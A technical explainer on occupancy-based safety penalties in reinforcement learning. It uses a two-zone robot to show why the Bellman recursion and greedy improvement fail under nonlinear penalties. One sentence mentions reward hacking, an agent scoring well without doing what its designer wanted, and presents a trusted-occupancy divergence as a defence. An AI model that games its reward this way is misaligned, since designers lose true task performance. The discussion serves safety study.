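# State-occupancy penalties in safe reinforcement learning: why the Bellman recursion fails and how the problem is handled

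## What is a penalty on state occupancy, and why would a safety designer use one?

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. A state-occupancy penalty is an amount the designer subtracts from that reward, based on how the agent divides its time among the situations, or states, it can be in. A designer might want a delivery robot to spend at most 5% of its time on a crowded street, or to keep roughly to the places where an older, trusted controller used to go. Whether the robot meets these requirements depends on its whole pattern of behaviour, so a single visit to the street doesn't settle it. This is awkward for the standard algorithms, most of which score behaviour one step at a time.

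### The standard problem

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states and a set of actions. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, it receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and lands in state $s'$ with probability $P(s'|s,a)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, $\pi(a|s)$, which gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

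Suppose a robot works in two zones, one safe and one risky. At each step it either stays or moves to the other zone. It earns a reward of 1 for each step in the risky zone and 0 for each step in the safe one.

The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the discounted reward that an agent can expect if it starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The Q-function $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the agent first takes action $a$ and only then follows $\pi$. For the best policy, both functions satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

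$$V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a), \qquad Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V^*(s')$$

In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting as well as possible from wherever it leads. The optimal value functions are the only solutions of these equations (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*), so an agent that solves them can take the action with the highest $Q^*$ in every state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the risky zone has value $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, because the robot can stay there and collect 1 at every step forever. From the safe zone, moving is worth 9 and staying one more step is worth 8.1, so the robot should move, and the safe zone has value 9.

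An agent that does not know the transition probabilities can still find $Q^*$ from experience. In Q-learning it keeps a table of estimates, and after each step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$ it changes one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The first two terms in the bracket are the target, a new estimate of the action's value, and the step size $\eta$ sets how far the old estimate moves towards it. Suppose every entry starts at 0 and $\eta = 0.5$. The robot stays one step in the risky zone, earns 1, and the entry for that action rises to 0.5. If it later moves there from the safe zone, the target is $0 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ and the entry for moving rises to 0.225. Updates like these spread the reward's effect to earlier actions, one step at a time. With a table, the method converges to $Q^*$ if the agent keeps trying every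 action in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

The experience can come from any policy, including an old one, because the reward for a step depends only on the state and the action. The update does not use how often the agent visits $s$.

### Occupancy, or where the time goes

The discounted occupancy measure of a policy records exactly that:

$$d_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \,\Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

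The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the entries add up to 1, so each is a share of discounted time. Some papers leave the factor out, so their entries add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. If the robot starts in the safe zone, crosses into the risky zone at once and never returns, its share of time in the risky zone is 0.9. If it switches zones at every step, the share is $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$, about 0.47.

Without discounting, the natural counterpart is the long-run average share of steps spent in each state. Lee and Ryu (2026), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*, recall that this average always exists when there are finitely many states and actions. It may depend on where the agent starts. A stationary distribution is a set of shares that one more step under the policy leaves unchanged. It is unique when the policy has a single recurrent class, meaning one group of states that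 the agent eventually enters, never leaves and keeps revisiting. If this holds for every policy, the MDP is *unichain*. Many works, including *Regret Analysis of Average-Reward Unichain MDPs via an Actor-Critic Approach* (2025), assume a unichain MDP because the stationary distribution then does not depend on the start.

The two-zone robot violates the assumption. If its policy is always to stay put, each zone is its own recurrent class, and the occupancy depends on where the robot starts. If its policy is always to move, there is one class and the unique stationary distribution is half and half, but the probability of finding the robot in the risky zone alternates between 0 and 1 forever. That probability is guaranteed to converge only if the chain is also aperiodic, meaning that it does not cycle through its states with a fixed period. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in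 Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) fixes both problems by adding, in every state, a small probability of jumping back to the starting distribution. Discounting has the same effect, because the discounted occupancy is the stationary distribution of an agent that restarts with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step. It is therefore always well defined once the starting distribution is.

An occupancy is an average over many possible runs, so it can misrepresent the safety of any single run. A robot that starts in either zone with equal chance and never moves has an occupancy of one half in the risky zone, yet every run spends all of its time there or none. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, show that for a unichain and aperiodic process the long-run average along one run agrees with the average over runs. They also show that when the two differ,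 the average over runs can be badly misleading. In their example, a delivery robot can take a short route through a crowd, with a 1% chance of destruction on each trip, or a longer safe route. The short route averages about 89 points per trip, against 80 for the safe one, but a robot that keeps taking it will almost surely be destroyed. Its long-run occupancy is entirely in the destroyed state, which the per-trip score does not reflect.

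### Return as a sum over occupancies

Expected return is a sum over time. Grouping the terms by state and action instead gives

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big] = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, d_\pi(s,a)$$

The right-hand side is the inner product of the reward and the occupancy, which multiplies each reward by the share of time the agent spends collecting it and sums the results. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) proves the identity for both the discounted case and the long-run average. For the robot that crosses at once, the left side is $0.1 \times 9$ and the right side is $1 \times 0.9$, so both equal $0.9$.

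So a designer can think of RL as choosing an occupancy. The choice is not free, because an agent can only leave a state as often as it arrives there. With $\mu$ for the starting distribution, every achievable occupancy is non-negative and satisfies the flow constraints

$$\sum_a d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s|s',a')\, d(s',a') \quad \text{for every state } s$$

The left side is the time spent in $s$. The right side counts arrivals in $s$, either at the start or from another step. In the long-run version, the starting term and $\gamma$ drop out, and the occupancies must add up to 1. For the robot, the long-run equation means that it enters the risky zone as often as it leaves.

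The constraints are also sufficient: any $d$ that satisfies them is the occupancy of some policy, and the policy is easy to read off:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{d(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} d(s,a')}$$

In a state that the agent never visits, the formula's denominator is zero and the policy can choose any action; Zahavy and colleagues pick actions uniformly. Suppose the designer wants the robot in the risky zone for a quarter of the time in the long run. One achievable occupancy has it staying in the safe zone on half of all steps, crossing out on a quarter and crossing back on a quarter. The formula then gives a policy that crosses from the safe zone with probability $0.25/0.75 = 1/3$ and always returns from the risky zone. In the long-run case, the formula needs a single recurrent class. Staying in the safe zone half the time and in the risky zone half the time satisfies the constraints, but a robot that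 follows the resulting policy never leaves the zone it started in. Policies that remember the past produce the same set of occupancies as policies that look only at the current state, as Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2020) remark in *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*.

The flow constraints are linear, so the achievable occupancies form a convex polytope, a flat-sided region that contains the average of any two of its points. Maximising ordinary reward over this region is a linear program.

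### A fixed cost is still linear

The simplest way to keep an agent out of a bad state is to give it a fixed penalty $\kappa$ for every step that lands there. The expected penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is then $\kappa$ times the probability of landing in the bad state. The total penalty is the sum of these expected penalties weighted by the occupancy $d(s,a)$, so it is linear in the occupancy. The designer can subtract the penalty from the reward and run Q-learning as before. This safety penalty is often sensible, and it raises none of the difficulties that a nonlinear penalty does.

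A hard limit on an expected cumulative cost is linear too. An MDP with such limits is called a constrained MDP, and each limit removes the part of the polytope on one side of a hyperplane. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a short proof that the remaining safe occupancies also form a polytope. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly classes constrained RL as a linear special case of a broader problem.

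A fixed penalty for each step in the risky zone cannot make the robot use the zone in moderation. If the penalty is $\kappa$, the robot's net reward there is $1-\kappa$ per step. In the long run, it should stay in the zone if $\kappa$ is below 1 and avoid it if $\kappa$ is above 1. If $\kappa$ is exactly 1, every policy does equally well, so no value of $\kappa$ singles out the policy that spends a quarter of its time there.

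A penalty that grows faster than the time spent in the risky zone can make an intermediate amount of time there optimal. Let $x$ be the long-run share of time the robot spends in the zone, and let the penalty be $2x^2$. The robot's objective, reward minus penalty, is $x - 2x^2$, which peaks at $x = 1/4$ with a value of $1/8$. Each extra bit of time in the zone adds more penalty than the last, and at one quarter the added penalty equals the added reward.

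Zahavy and colleagues prove more generally that, for some convex goals, no fixed reward has the same set of optimal policies. Every fixed reward has an optimal policy that never randomises, but some goals, such as spreading the occupancy as evenly as possible, can require randomisation. Murphy, following Richard Sutton, uses the term "reward hypothesis" for the idea that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. The proof shows that, at the least, this reward cannot always be a fixed function of state and action.

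RL with an arbitrary objective $F(d)$ is called general-utility RL. When $F$ is concave (or, for a cost, convex), it is also called concave-utility or convex RL. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) groups the problems by how they can be solved: standard and constrained MDPs are linear programs over the occupancies, convex MDPs are convex programs, and everything else needs local search. Convexity means that the penalty on the average of two occupancies is never more than the average of their penalties. When such a penalty is subtracted from a linear reward, any local maximum over the occupancies is also a global maximum, so an optimiser can't get stuck at a worse one. However, the Bellman recursion no longer holds once the cost of a step depends on the rest of the policy.

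### The caution penalties

The most useful catalogue of occupancy penalties for safety comes from Zhang, Bedi and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Risk in the Dual Domain*. Earlier work had mostly attached risk to the total return, for example by replacing its expectation with a risk measure. Problems of that kind are typically time-inconsistent, meaning that a plan which is best today may stop being best halfway through, and the methods then available did not reach near-optimal solutions in polynomial time. Zhang and colleagues attach risk to the occupancy instead and call it caution. With occupancies written as shares of time, the designer maximises

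$$\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d(s,a) - c\,\rho(d)$$

where $\rho$ is the caution penalty and $c > 0$ is its weight.

The most direct of their penalties is a log barrier. Suppose the agent should be inside a safe set for more than a share $1-\delta$ of its time, and write $d(\text{safe})$ for the share it actually spends there. The penalty is

$$\rho(d) = -\log\big(d(\text{safe}) - (1-\delta)\big)$$

The penalty is mild while the agent is far from the limit and grows without bound as the agent nears it. It is convex because $-\log$ is convex and $d(\text{safe})$ is linear in $d$. A sum of such terms can enforce several requirements at once, such as minimum returns on several jobs. At the exact optimum, any positive $c$ keeps the agent within the limit, and a larger $c$ keeps it further inside.

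When there are several danger sets $S_1, \dots, S_m$, a designer may care most about the worst of them:

$$\rho(d) = \max_j\, d(S_j)$$

One robot might spend 10% of its time on one dangerous street and 2% on another, while a second robot spends 6% on each. A fixed penalty per step on these streets gives both robots the same total, but the peak penalty is 0.10 for the first and 0.06 for the second. The peak penalty might be the right choice if each street has its own residents, who gain nothing when a robot spends less time on the other street. This penalty is convex because it is a maximum of linear functions.

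Variance is the familiar measure of risk from finance, and here it causes trouble. Let $R(s,a)$ be the expected squared reward. The variance of the reward per step is

$$\rho(d) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,d(s,a) - \Big(\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d(s,a)\Big)^2$$

This is a linear term minus a square, which is not convex. The two-zone robot's per-step variance, for example, is $x(1-x)$, which is zero if the robot never enters the risky zone and also zero if it never leaves. An optimiser can therefore settle on staying in the risky zone. For this penalty, Zhang and colleagues guarantee only an approximately stationary point of a surrogate problem. Per-step variance also differs from the variance of the total return. A robot that alternates strictly between the zones has the largest possible per-step variance, but its total return is entirely predictable.

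The last penalty measures distance from a trusted occupancy $\bar d$, which the designer might estimate from demonstrations or from an older policy:

$$\rho(d) = \mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,\bar d) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\log\frac{d(s,a)}{\bar d(s,a)}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is convex. It is zero when the agent divides its time exactly as the trusted policy did, and infinite if the agent spends any time where the trusted policy spent none. If the demonstrations show only states, the same formula works on the states alone. Zhang and colleagues mention other convex distances that would work, including a simple quadratic. The penalty $2x^2$ is one such quadratic, the squared distance between the robot's shares of time in the two zones and those of a policy that never leaves the safe zone. Divergences from a trusted occupancy are also a possible defence against reward hacking,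 where an agent scores well without doing what its designer wanted.

The penalties behave quite differently in the two-zone robot example. The barrier allows the robot to spend at most 30% of its time in the risky zone, and the trusted policy spends 10% there. Logarithms are natural, and the divergence is over states only.

| Share of time in the risky zone | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
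| Fixed charge of 2 per step (linear) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Squared distance from "always safe" (convex) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Log barrier (convex) | 1.20 | 1.61 | 3.00 | infinite | infinite |
| Per-step variance (not convex) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Divergence from the trusted policy (convex) | 0.11 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 2.30 |

In the bottom row, oddly, a robot that stays out of the risky zone altogether receives a slightly larger penalty than one that spends a quarter of its time there. The divergence measures unfamiliarity, so it is only as good a guide to danger as the trusted policy was.

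A penalty can be convex and still fall outside the guarantees in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026). Those guarantees require extra conditions, such as a utility that splits into separate terms for separate entries of the occupancy, and general constraint penalties may not meet them. According to *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026), far fewer papers study convex RL with safety or similarly complex constraints than without constraints.

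Zhang and colleagues tested two of their penalties on a 10-by-10 grid where the agent did not always move as intended. With the variance penalty, the agent avoided the cells with the most negative rewards and still reached the goal. Over 100 simulated runs, its average return was comparable to that of an agent without the penalty, with lower variance. The grid favoured this penalty because the steady rewards lay on the safe route.

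To test the divergence penalty, Zhang and colleagues first trained a policy in a world where each step in one region incurred a penalty of 5. They then removed that region's penalty, made moves go astray less often, and trained a new agent with the old policy's occupancy as its reference. The new agent learned faster than one trained without the divergence penalty and kept away from the region, which the other agent did not. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a mouse that refuses food from a once-electrified tray after the current is off. A designer would want this behavior if the danger might return, but if it is gone for good, the agent is needlessly avoiding a harmless part of the grid.

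## Which step of the Bellman argument fails?

A nonlinear occupancy penalty invalidates one step in the proof of the Bellman optimality equation. The theory for evaluating a fixed policy still holds. The two-zone robot is simple enough to show both facts with exact numbers.

### The two zones, set up exactly

The safe zone is A, the risky zone is B, and each action names the zone that the robot will occupy next. As before, a step in B earns a reward of 1 and a step in A earns 0. Let $m$ be the long-run share of time that the robot's policy spends in B. Each step in B also incurs a penalty of $2m$, so the penalty per step rises as the robot spends more of its time there. Similarly, residents of a street might mind each delivery robot more if one passed every minute than if one passed every hour.

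The net reward for a step in B is $1-2m$, and the robot collects it on a share $m$ of its steps. Its long-run average is therefore

$$F = m(1-2m) = m - 2m^2$$

This is the squared penalty from before, now applied at each step, so the best share of time to spend in B is still $m = 1/4$, where $F = 1/8$. A robot that never enters B gets 0, and so does one that spends half its time there. A robot that never leaves B gets $-1$.

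In general, let $f(d)$ be a table of net rewards, one entry per state and action, that may change with the occupancy $d$. The objective is the inner product $F(d) = \langle d, f(d)\rangle$. *Online Episodic Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Marin Moreno, Eldowa and colleagues, 2025) lists this form as a case of mean-field control, where a planner chooses one policy for a whole population and costs depend on how the population is distributed.

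### The line that fails

A policy that starts in state $s$ consists of a first action $a$ and a continuation $\sigma$, which is the plan for everything afterwards. The best achievable value is the largest sum of immediate reward and discounted continuation value:

$$V^*(s) = \max_{a,\,\sigma}\Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V_\sigma(s') \Big]$$

Randomising the first action can't help, because it only averages the values of the individual actions. The proof now moves the maximum over continuations inside the bracket:

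$$V^*(s) = \max_{a}\Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, \max_{\sigma} V_\sigma(s') \Big]$$

The inner maximum is $V^*(s')$ by definition, and the Bellman equation follows.

Moving the maximum is valid because $r(s,a)$ does not depend on $\sigma$, so the choice of continuation cannot change the immediate reward. In addition, $V_\sigma(s')$ depends only on what happens from $s'$ onwards, so the agent can choose the best continuation for each $s'$ separately. Both facts follow from the definition of an MDP, which fixes the reward function before a policy is chosen.

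With an occupancy penalty, the reward table becomes $r_\pi(s,a)$, where $\pi$ includes the continuation $\sigma$. Changing $\sigma$ changes the occupancy, which changes the reward at the first step as well as at every later one. Because the first reward now depends on $\sigma$, we can no longer move the maximum over $\sigma$ past it and inside the expectation over next states.

The recursion fails even for a robot that works for only two steps. Let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be its probabilities of choosing B on the first and second steps, so that the expected share of time in B is $(b_1+b_2)/2$. With the same objective, the robot does best when $b_1 + b_2 = 1/2$, so the best $b_2$ is 1/2 if $b_1 = 0$ and 0 if $b_1 = 1/2$. A Bellman calculation works backwards from the last step, so it needs the best $b_2$ before $b_1$ is known, and the recursion can't start.

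### Evaluation survives, improvement does not

Suppose the designer holds one policy fixed. Its occupancy is then a fixed set of numbers, and the penalty is a fixed table. The value of the policy satisfies

$$V_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[\, r_\pi(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V_\pi(s')\Big]$$

by the usual argument, which involves no maximum. A penalty that the designer evaluates at the current occupancy and then treats as an ordinary fixed cost is a *frozen* penalty. The reward that remains after subtracting it is the frozen reward.

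Suppose a robot chooses B with probability 1/4 from either zone. It spends a share $m = 1/4$ of its time in B, so its frozen reward is $1 - 2\times\tfrac14 = \tfrac12$ in B and 0 in A. Its average reward is $\tfrac14 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac18$, which equals $F$, so evaluation gives the correct value here.

The objective $F$ has no recursion from state to state, but any fixed table of rewards does. Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on variational policy gradients, write that the value function is not even well defined for general utilities, and that Q-learning and other temporal-difference methods, which update an estimate towards the next reward plus the next estimate, do not apply. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) likewise finds that general utilities violate the key assumption behind these methods. But Zhang and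 colleagues also define a Q-function for an arbitrary table of rewards, and *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* computes a Q-function at every iteration of its algorithm, which builds a new table for each new policy and evaluates the policy on that table.

The argument fails when the agent uses those values to choose a better policy. In an ordinary MDP, the policy improvement theorem guarantees that this step works. Suppose that, from every state, following a new policy $\pi'$ for one step and the old policy $\pi$ thereafter is at least as good as following $\pi$ throughout. Then the same holds for two steps of $\pi'$, then three, and so on. In the limit, the agent follows $\pi'$ forever, and its total reward is the value of $\pi'$, which is therefore at least the value of $\pi$.

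With an occupancy penalty, every step of this argument holds except the last. The limit is the value of $\pi'$ under the penalties computed from $\pi$'s occupancy. Once the agent adopts $\pi'$, its occupancy changes, so those penalties no longer apply.

For the robot with $m = 1/4$, one round of greedy improvement replaces the best possible policy with the worst. The robot's next move has the same probabilities from either zone, so being in B rather than A is worth exactly one step's difference in frozen reward, which is 1/2. Choosing B therefore looks better than choosing A by 1/2 everywhere, and the greedy policy always chooses B. Under that policy $m = 1$, so the penalty for each step in B is 2 and the average reward is $-1$.

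Q-learning has no separate policy-evaluation step to keep. Its target contains $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, so every update assumes that the agent will act greedily later and that the rewards will stay as they are now. Milosevic and Scherf single out Q-learning because the Bellman optimality equation does not describe the optimal policy of the nonlinear problem. They argue that common actor-critic methods can carry over if the reward has the right form. These methods estimate the value of the current policy and then change the policy slightly, and a differentiable nonlinear objective is nearly linear over a small change.

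A second, more practical difficulty is that stored net rewards become outdated. A step in B recorded when $m$ was 0.1 has a stored net reward of 0.8, but the same step has a net reward of 0 if $m$ is now 0.5. A designer can fix this by storing only the state and action and recalculating the penalty when the agent reuses the step. The maximum in the target still doesn't account for how the penalties will change under the next policy.

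### The gain that a frozen reward leaves out

The size of the error has an exact formula. Let the agent move from occupancy $d$ to occupancy $d'$. Adding and subtracting $\langle d', f(d)\rangle$ gives

$$F(d') - F(d) = \underbrace{\langle d'-d,\ f(d)\rangle}_{\text{frozen gain}} \;+\; \underbrace{\langle d',\ f(d')-f(d)\rangle}_{\text{repricing}}$$

The frozen gain is the benefit of spending time differently while the net rewards stay at their current values. The repricing term is the change in the net rewards, weighted by how the agent will spend its time after the move. Q-learning on a frozen reward maximises the frozen gain and leaves out the repricing term.

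In the two-zone example, the frozen gain is $(m'-m)(1-2m)$ and the repricing term is $-2m'(m'-m)$.

| Change in the share of time in B | Frozen gain | Repricing | True change in $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | +1/4 | −1/8 | +1/8 |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | +1/8 | −1/4 | −1/8 |
| 1/4 to 1 | +3/8 | −3/2 | −9/8 |
| 1 to 1/4 | +3/4 | +3/8 | +9/8 |

When the robot's use of B rises from 0 to 1/4, the frozen reward overstates the gain but has the right sign. When it rises from 1/4 to 1/2, Q-learning calculates a gain of 1/8, but the robot loses 1/8. The repricing term is positive in the last row because using B less also lowers the penalty on each step the robot still takes there.

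One might hope that smaller changes would make the repricing term negligible. They don't. If the share rises by a small amount $\delta$, the frozen gain is $(1-2m)\,\delta$ and the repricing term is about $-2m\,\delta$, so both shrink in proportion. At $m = 1/4$ they cancel, which is why 1/4 is the optimum, but the frozen reward still favours more time in B. Cautious steps on this frozen reward will carry the robot past the optimum, only more slowly. (A different frozen reward, the derivative of $F$, does account for repricing over small steps.)

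If $f$ does not depend on $d$, as with a fixed charge per step in B, then $f(d') = f(d)$ and the repricing term is zero. The frozen gain is then the whole gain, so Q-learning works. The total charge still depends on the policy, as every expected return in RL does, but this does not break the Bellman recursion.

A per-step cost that changes with the policy can sometimes be replaced with a fixed one. Suppose the robot pays an insurance premium of $2m$ on every step, whichever state it is in. Its average reward is then $m - 2m = -m$, which is linear in $m$. A naive learner that treated the premium as a constant would head for B, because the premium is the same in every state and so would not affect its choice. But the designer can replace the premium with a fixed charge of 2 per step in B. This gives the same objective, and ordinary Q-learning then correctly keeps the robot in A. For the objective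 $m - 2m^2$, no fixed charge can repair the Bellman argument, because the objective is nonlinear in the occupancy $m$.

How the designer assigns the penalty to steps also matters. A penalty of $2m$ for each step in B gives the same $F$ as a penalty of $2m^2$ for every step in either zone. When frozen, the first penalty discourages B somewhat, but the second has no effect on the robot's choices because it is the same in both zones. A frozen reward can therefore score the current policy correctly but be a poor guide for choosing the next one.

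### The best policy has to randomise

The robot has only four deterministic stationary policies, meaning policies that always take the same action in the same zone.

| From A, go to | From B, go to | $m$ | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 | 0 |
| B | A | 1/2 | 0 |
| B | B | 1 | −1 |
| A | B | 0 or 1, depending on the start | 0 or −1 |

No deterministic stationary policy does better than 0, but the optimum is 1/8. A stationary policy must randomise to reach it. If the robot chooses B with probability $p$ from A and $q$ from B, its long-run share of time in B is $m = p/(1+p-q)$. The optimal share is 1/4, which the robot achieves whenever $q = 1-3p$ and $0 < p \le 1/3$, so infinitely many stationary policies are optimal. For example, the robot can choose B a quarter of the time from both zones, or cross from A a third of the time and always come straight back.

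In an ordinary MDP, an agent never needs to randomise. According to the lecture notes *MDP Basics*, there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. The value of a randomised choice is a weighted average of the actions' values, so it cannot exceed the value of the best action. *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives a version of this argument for problems with exponential discounting: if a randomised policy is optimal, then any policy that picks a maximising action of the Bellman equation in each state does equally well. The argument depends on the Bellman equation, so it does not apply here.

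*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* gives an even smaller example, with one state, two actions and a single step. The objective is the (slightly smoothed) entropy of the agent's choice, which is highest when the choice is most uncertain. This entropy is strictly concave and treats the two actions alike, so the unique optimum is to take each with probability 1/2. Picking a single best action therefore fails even without later steps, because the objective is curved in the probabilities.

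It also does not depend on the particular shape of $2m^2$. The same paper describes a safety penalty that is zero while each state's share stays within set limits and grows with the square of any violation. If the limit for B is 0.2 and the penalty above it is $10(m-0.2)^2$, the optimum is again $m = 0.25$, now with a value of 0.225. The robot exceeds the limit by 0.05 because a soft penalty this size is almost zero near the limit. The deterministic policies again reach a value of at most 0.

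A correct table of Q-values would not help the robot randomise properly. Choosing B has the higher Q-value if the net reward in B is positive, and choosing A does if it is negative. If the net reward is exactly zero, all the values tie, and the robot cannot work out from the table that it should choose B a quarter of the time rather than half.

A robot with memory could avoid randomising by spending three steps in A, then one in B, and repeating the cycle. This also gives $m = 1/4$, but the action in A depends on how long the robot has been there, which amounts to enlarging the state.

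A policy can also reach an average share of 1/4 by tossing a weighted coin once at the start, then staying in B forever with probability 1/4 and in A forever otherwise. This policy earns the full 1/8 if the score is computed from the average occupancy. If each run is scored separately, it earns $-1$ a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of $-1/4$. Mutti and colleagues have studied the difference between these two scores, and a designer should decide early which one the safety requirement is about. Average occupancy is the right quantity if the concern is the total burden that a large fleet puts on a street, but not if a single robot that never leaves the street is unacceptable. The policy that chooses B with probability 1/4 at every step meets both requirements, since every long run spends about a quarter of its time in B.

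### Why the cost of continuing depends on what happens elsewhere

Zhang and colleagues describe problems without additive rewards as "non-Markovian in the cost-to-go", where the cost-to-go is the cost of everything from the present state onwards. The phrase can mislead, because the robot's movements are still Markovian. The next zone depends only on the current zone and the action. In an ordinary MDP, an agent can work out the cost-to-go from the current state and the plan for the future. With an occupancy penalty, the cost-to-go also depends on behaviour in situations that the agent is not in and may never reach.

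Suppose a coin toss at the start of each day decides whether the robot works normally or has a fault that confines it to A until evening. The days are long enough that the starting zone doesn't matter. The designer applies the penalty to the average share of time in B over all days. If the robot spends a share $y$ of each normal day in B, the average is $m = y/2$. The best plan has $m = 1/4$, so $y = 1/2$.

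If the fault instead confines the robot to B and nothing else changes, the average is at least 1/2 whatever the robot chooses. Its best choice on a normal day is then to avoid B completely, so $y = 0$. A normal day has the same zones, moves and payments in both versions, but the robot's best behaviour on it differs because of what happens on other days.

In the original version of the fault, the best plan also changes after the coin toss. Before the toss, the best plan is $y = 1/2$. If the coin comes up normal and the designer applies the same formula to that day alone, the objective becomes $y - 2y^2$, and the best choice is $y = 1/4$. Under the original objective, a robot that keeps its first plan scores $1/8$, while a robot that revises its plan after each toss has $m = 1/8$ and scores only $3/32$.

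Economists and control theorists call such problems time-inconsistent. In *Time Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time*, Björk, Khapko and Murgoci (2016) study objectives that, like $m - 2m^2$ here, add an ordinary expectation to a nonlinear function of an expected value. They point out that no Bellman principle connects the problems the agent faces at different times and in different states, so it is unclear what "optimal" should mean.

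The argument fails because the square of an average can't be computed in stages the way an average can. Averaging the share of time in B within each kind of day and then across days gives the correct overall share. But with $y = 1/2$, the average of the two daily penalties is $1/4$, while the penalty on the overall average is $1/8$. The rule that lets expectations be taken in stages is called the tower property, and *A Nash-Type Fictitious Game Framework to Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Control Problems* (2019) describes the problem as the lack of a nonlinear tower property. Investors who dislike variance face the same difficulty, since variance contains the square of an average. *Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem* (2023) recovers a Bellman equation for that case by reformulating the problem with deterministic transitions.

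*A Theory of Time Inconsistent Optimal Control* (Björk and Murgoci, 2008) lists three responses to time inconsistency. The first is to dismiss the problem as silly. The second is to commit to the plan that is best at the start and follow it even if another plan looks better later. The third is to treat the agent's present and future selves as players in a game and look for a plan from which no self can gain by deviating. Work on occupancy penalties in RL normally takes the second approach implicitly. The designer scores a policy from a given starting distribution, trains it and then deploys it unchanged. This approach is coherent, and a best policy exists whenever $F$ is continuous over the achievable discounted occupancies, but the designer can't find that policy by solving smaller problems and combining their solutions.

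Discounting makes the two-zone robot time-inconsistent even without faults. In an ordinary discounted MDP, one policy can be optimal from every starting state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy that was optimal from both zones would need a discounted share of 1/4 in B from either start. But a robot that starts in A spends its first step there, so its share is 0.9 times the average share from wherever it goes next. If that average were 1/4, the share from A would be only 0.225, so no stationary policy is optimal from both zones.

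In the undiscounted version, however, the policy that is best today remains best tomorrow, because the long-run share does not depend on any finite initial period and the robot can reach a share of 1/4 from either zone. Greedy improvement still fails, as the jump from $1/8$ to $-1$ showed. Time inconsistency therefore often accompanies the failed Bellman step, but ruling it out does not make Q-learning safe to use.

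### What a fixed reward can and cannot do

The designer cannot always keep Q-learning by finding a fixed reward that leads to the same behaviour. Zahavy and colleagues show this in the result mentioned earlier, a lemma that for some MDP and some convex cost, no reward table $r(s,a)$ has the same set of optimal occupancies as the cost. Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024) restate the lemma for concave utilities in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*.

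The two-zone robot satisfies the lemma. Its long-run occupancies form a triangle whose corners correspond to staying in A, staying in B and alternating between them. A fixed reward is linear over the triangle, so its optima are a corner, a whole edge or the entire triangle. The occupancies with $m = 1/4$ lie on a line that cuts across the interior, so no fixed reward can have exactly those occupancies as its optima.

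However, the lemma requires only that the sets of optima cannot be identical, so it does not rule out a fixed reward under which the desired policy ties with others. In the robot example, a penalty of exactly 1 per step in B makes every share equally good. This is of little practical use, because a learner could settle on any of them. Zahavy and colleagues similarly note that, in their own method, even the ideal final reward would not generally be enough to recover the best policy.

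The lemma also proves only that *some* nonlinear goals have no equivalent fixed reward. If the robot's penalty were $m^2/4$ instead of $2m^2$, the objective would rise until $m = 1$. Staying in B would be the only optimal occupancy, and a fixed reward of 1 per step in B would produce it. If a single occupancy is optimal, a fixed reward can single it out exactly when it is a corner of the polytope. A weak penalty may leave the optimum at a corner, but a penalty meant to secure moderate use of a zone will usually move it off the corners, so the lemma usually applies where designers have the most reason to use an occupancy penalty.

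Finally, the lemma covers only fixed rewards that depend on the current state and action alone. It does not cover the method of Zahavy and colleagues, who solve the same problems by changing the reward during learning and averaging the occupancies of the resulting policies. It also does not cover rewards that depend on time or on additional information about the past.

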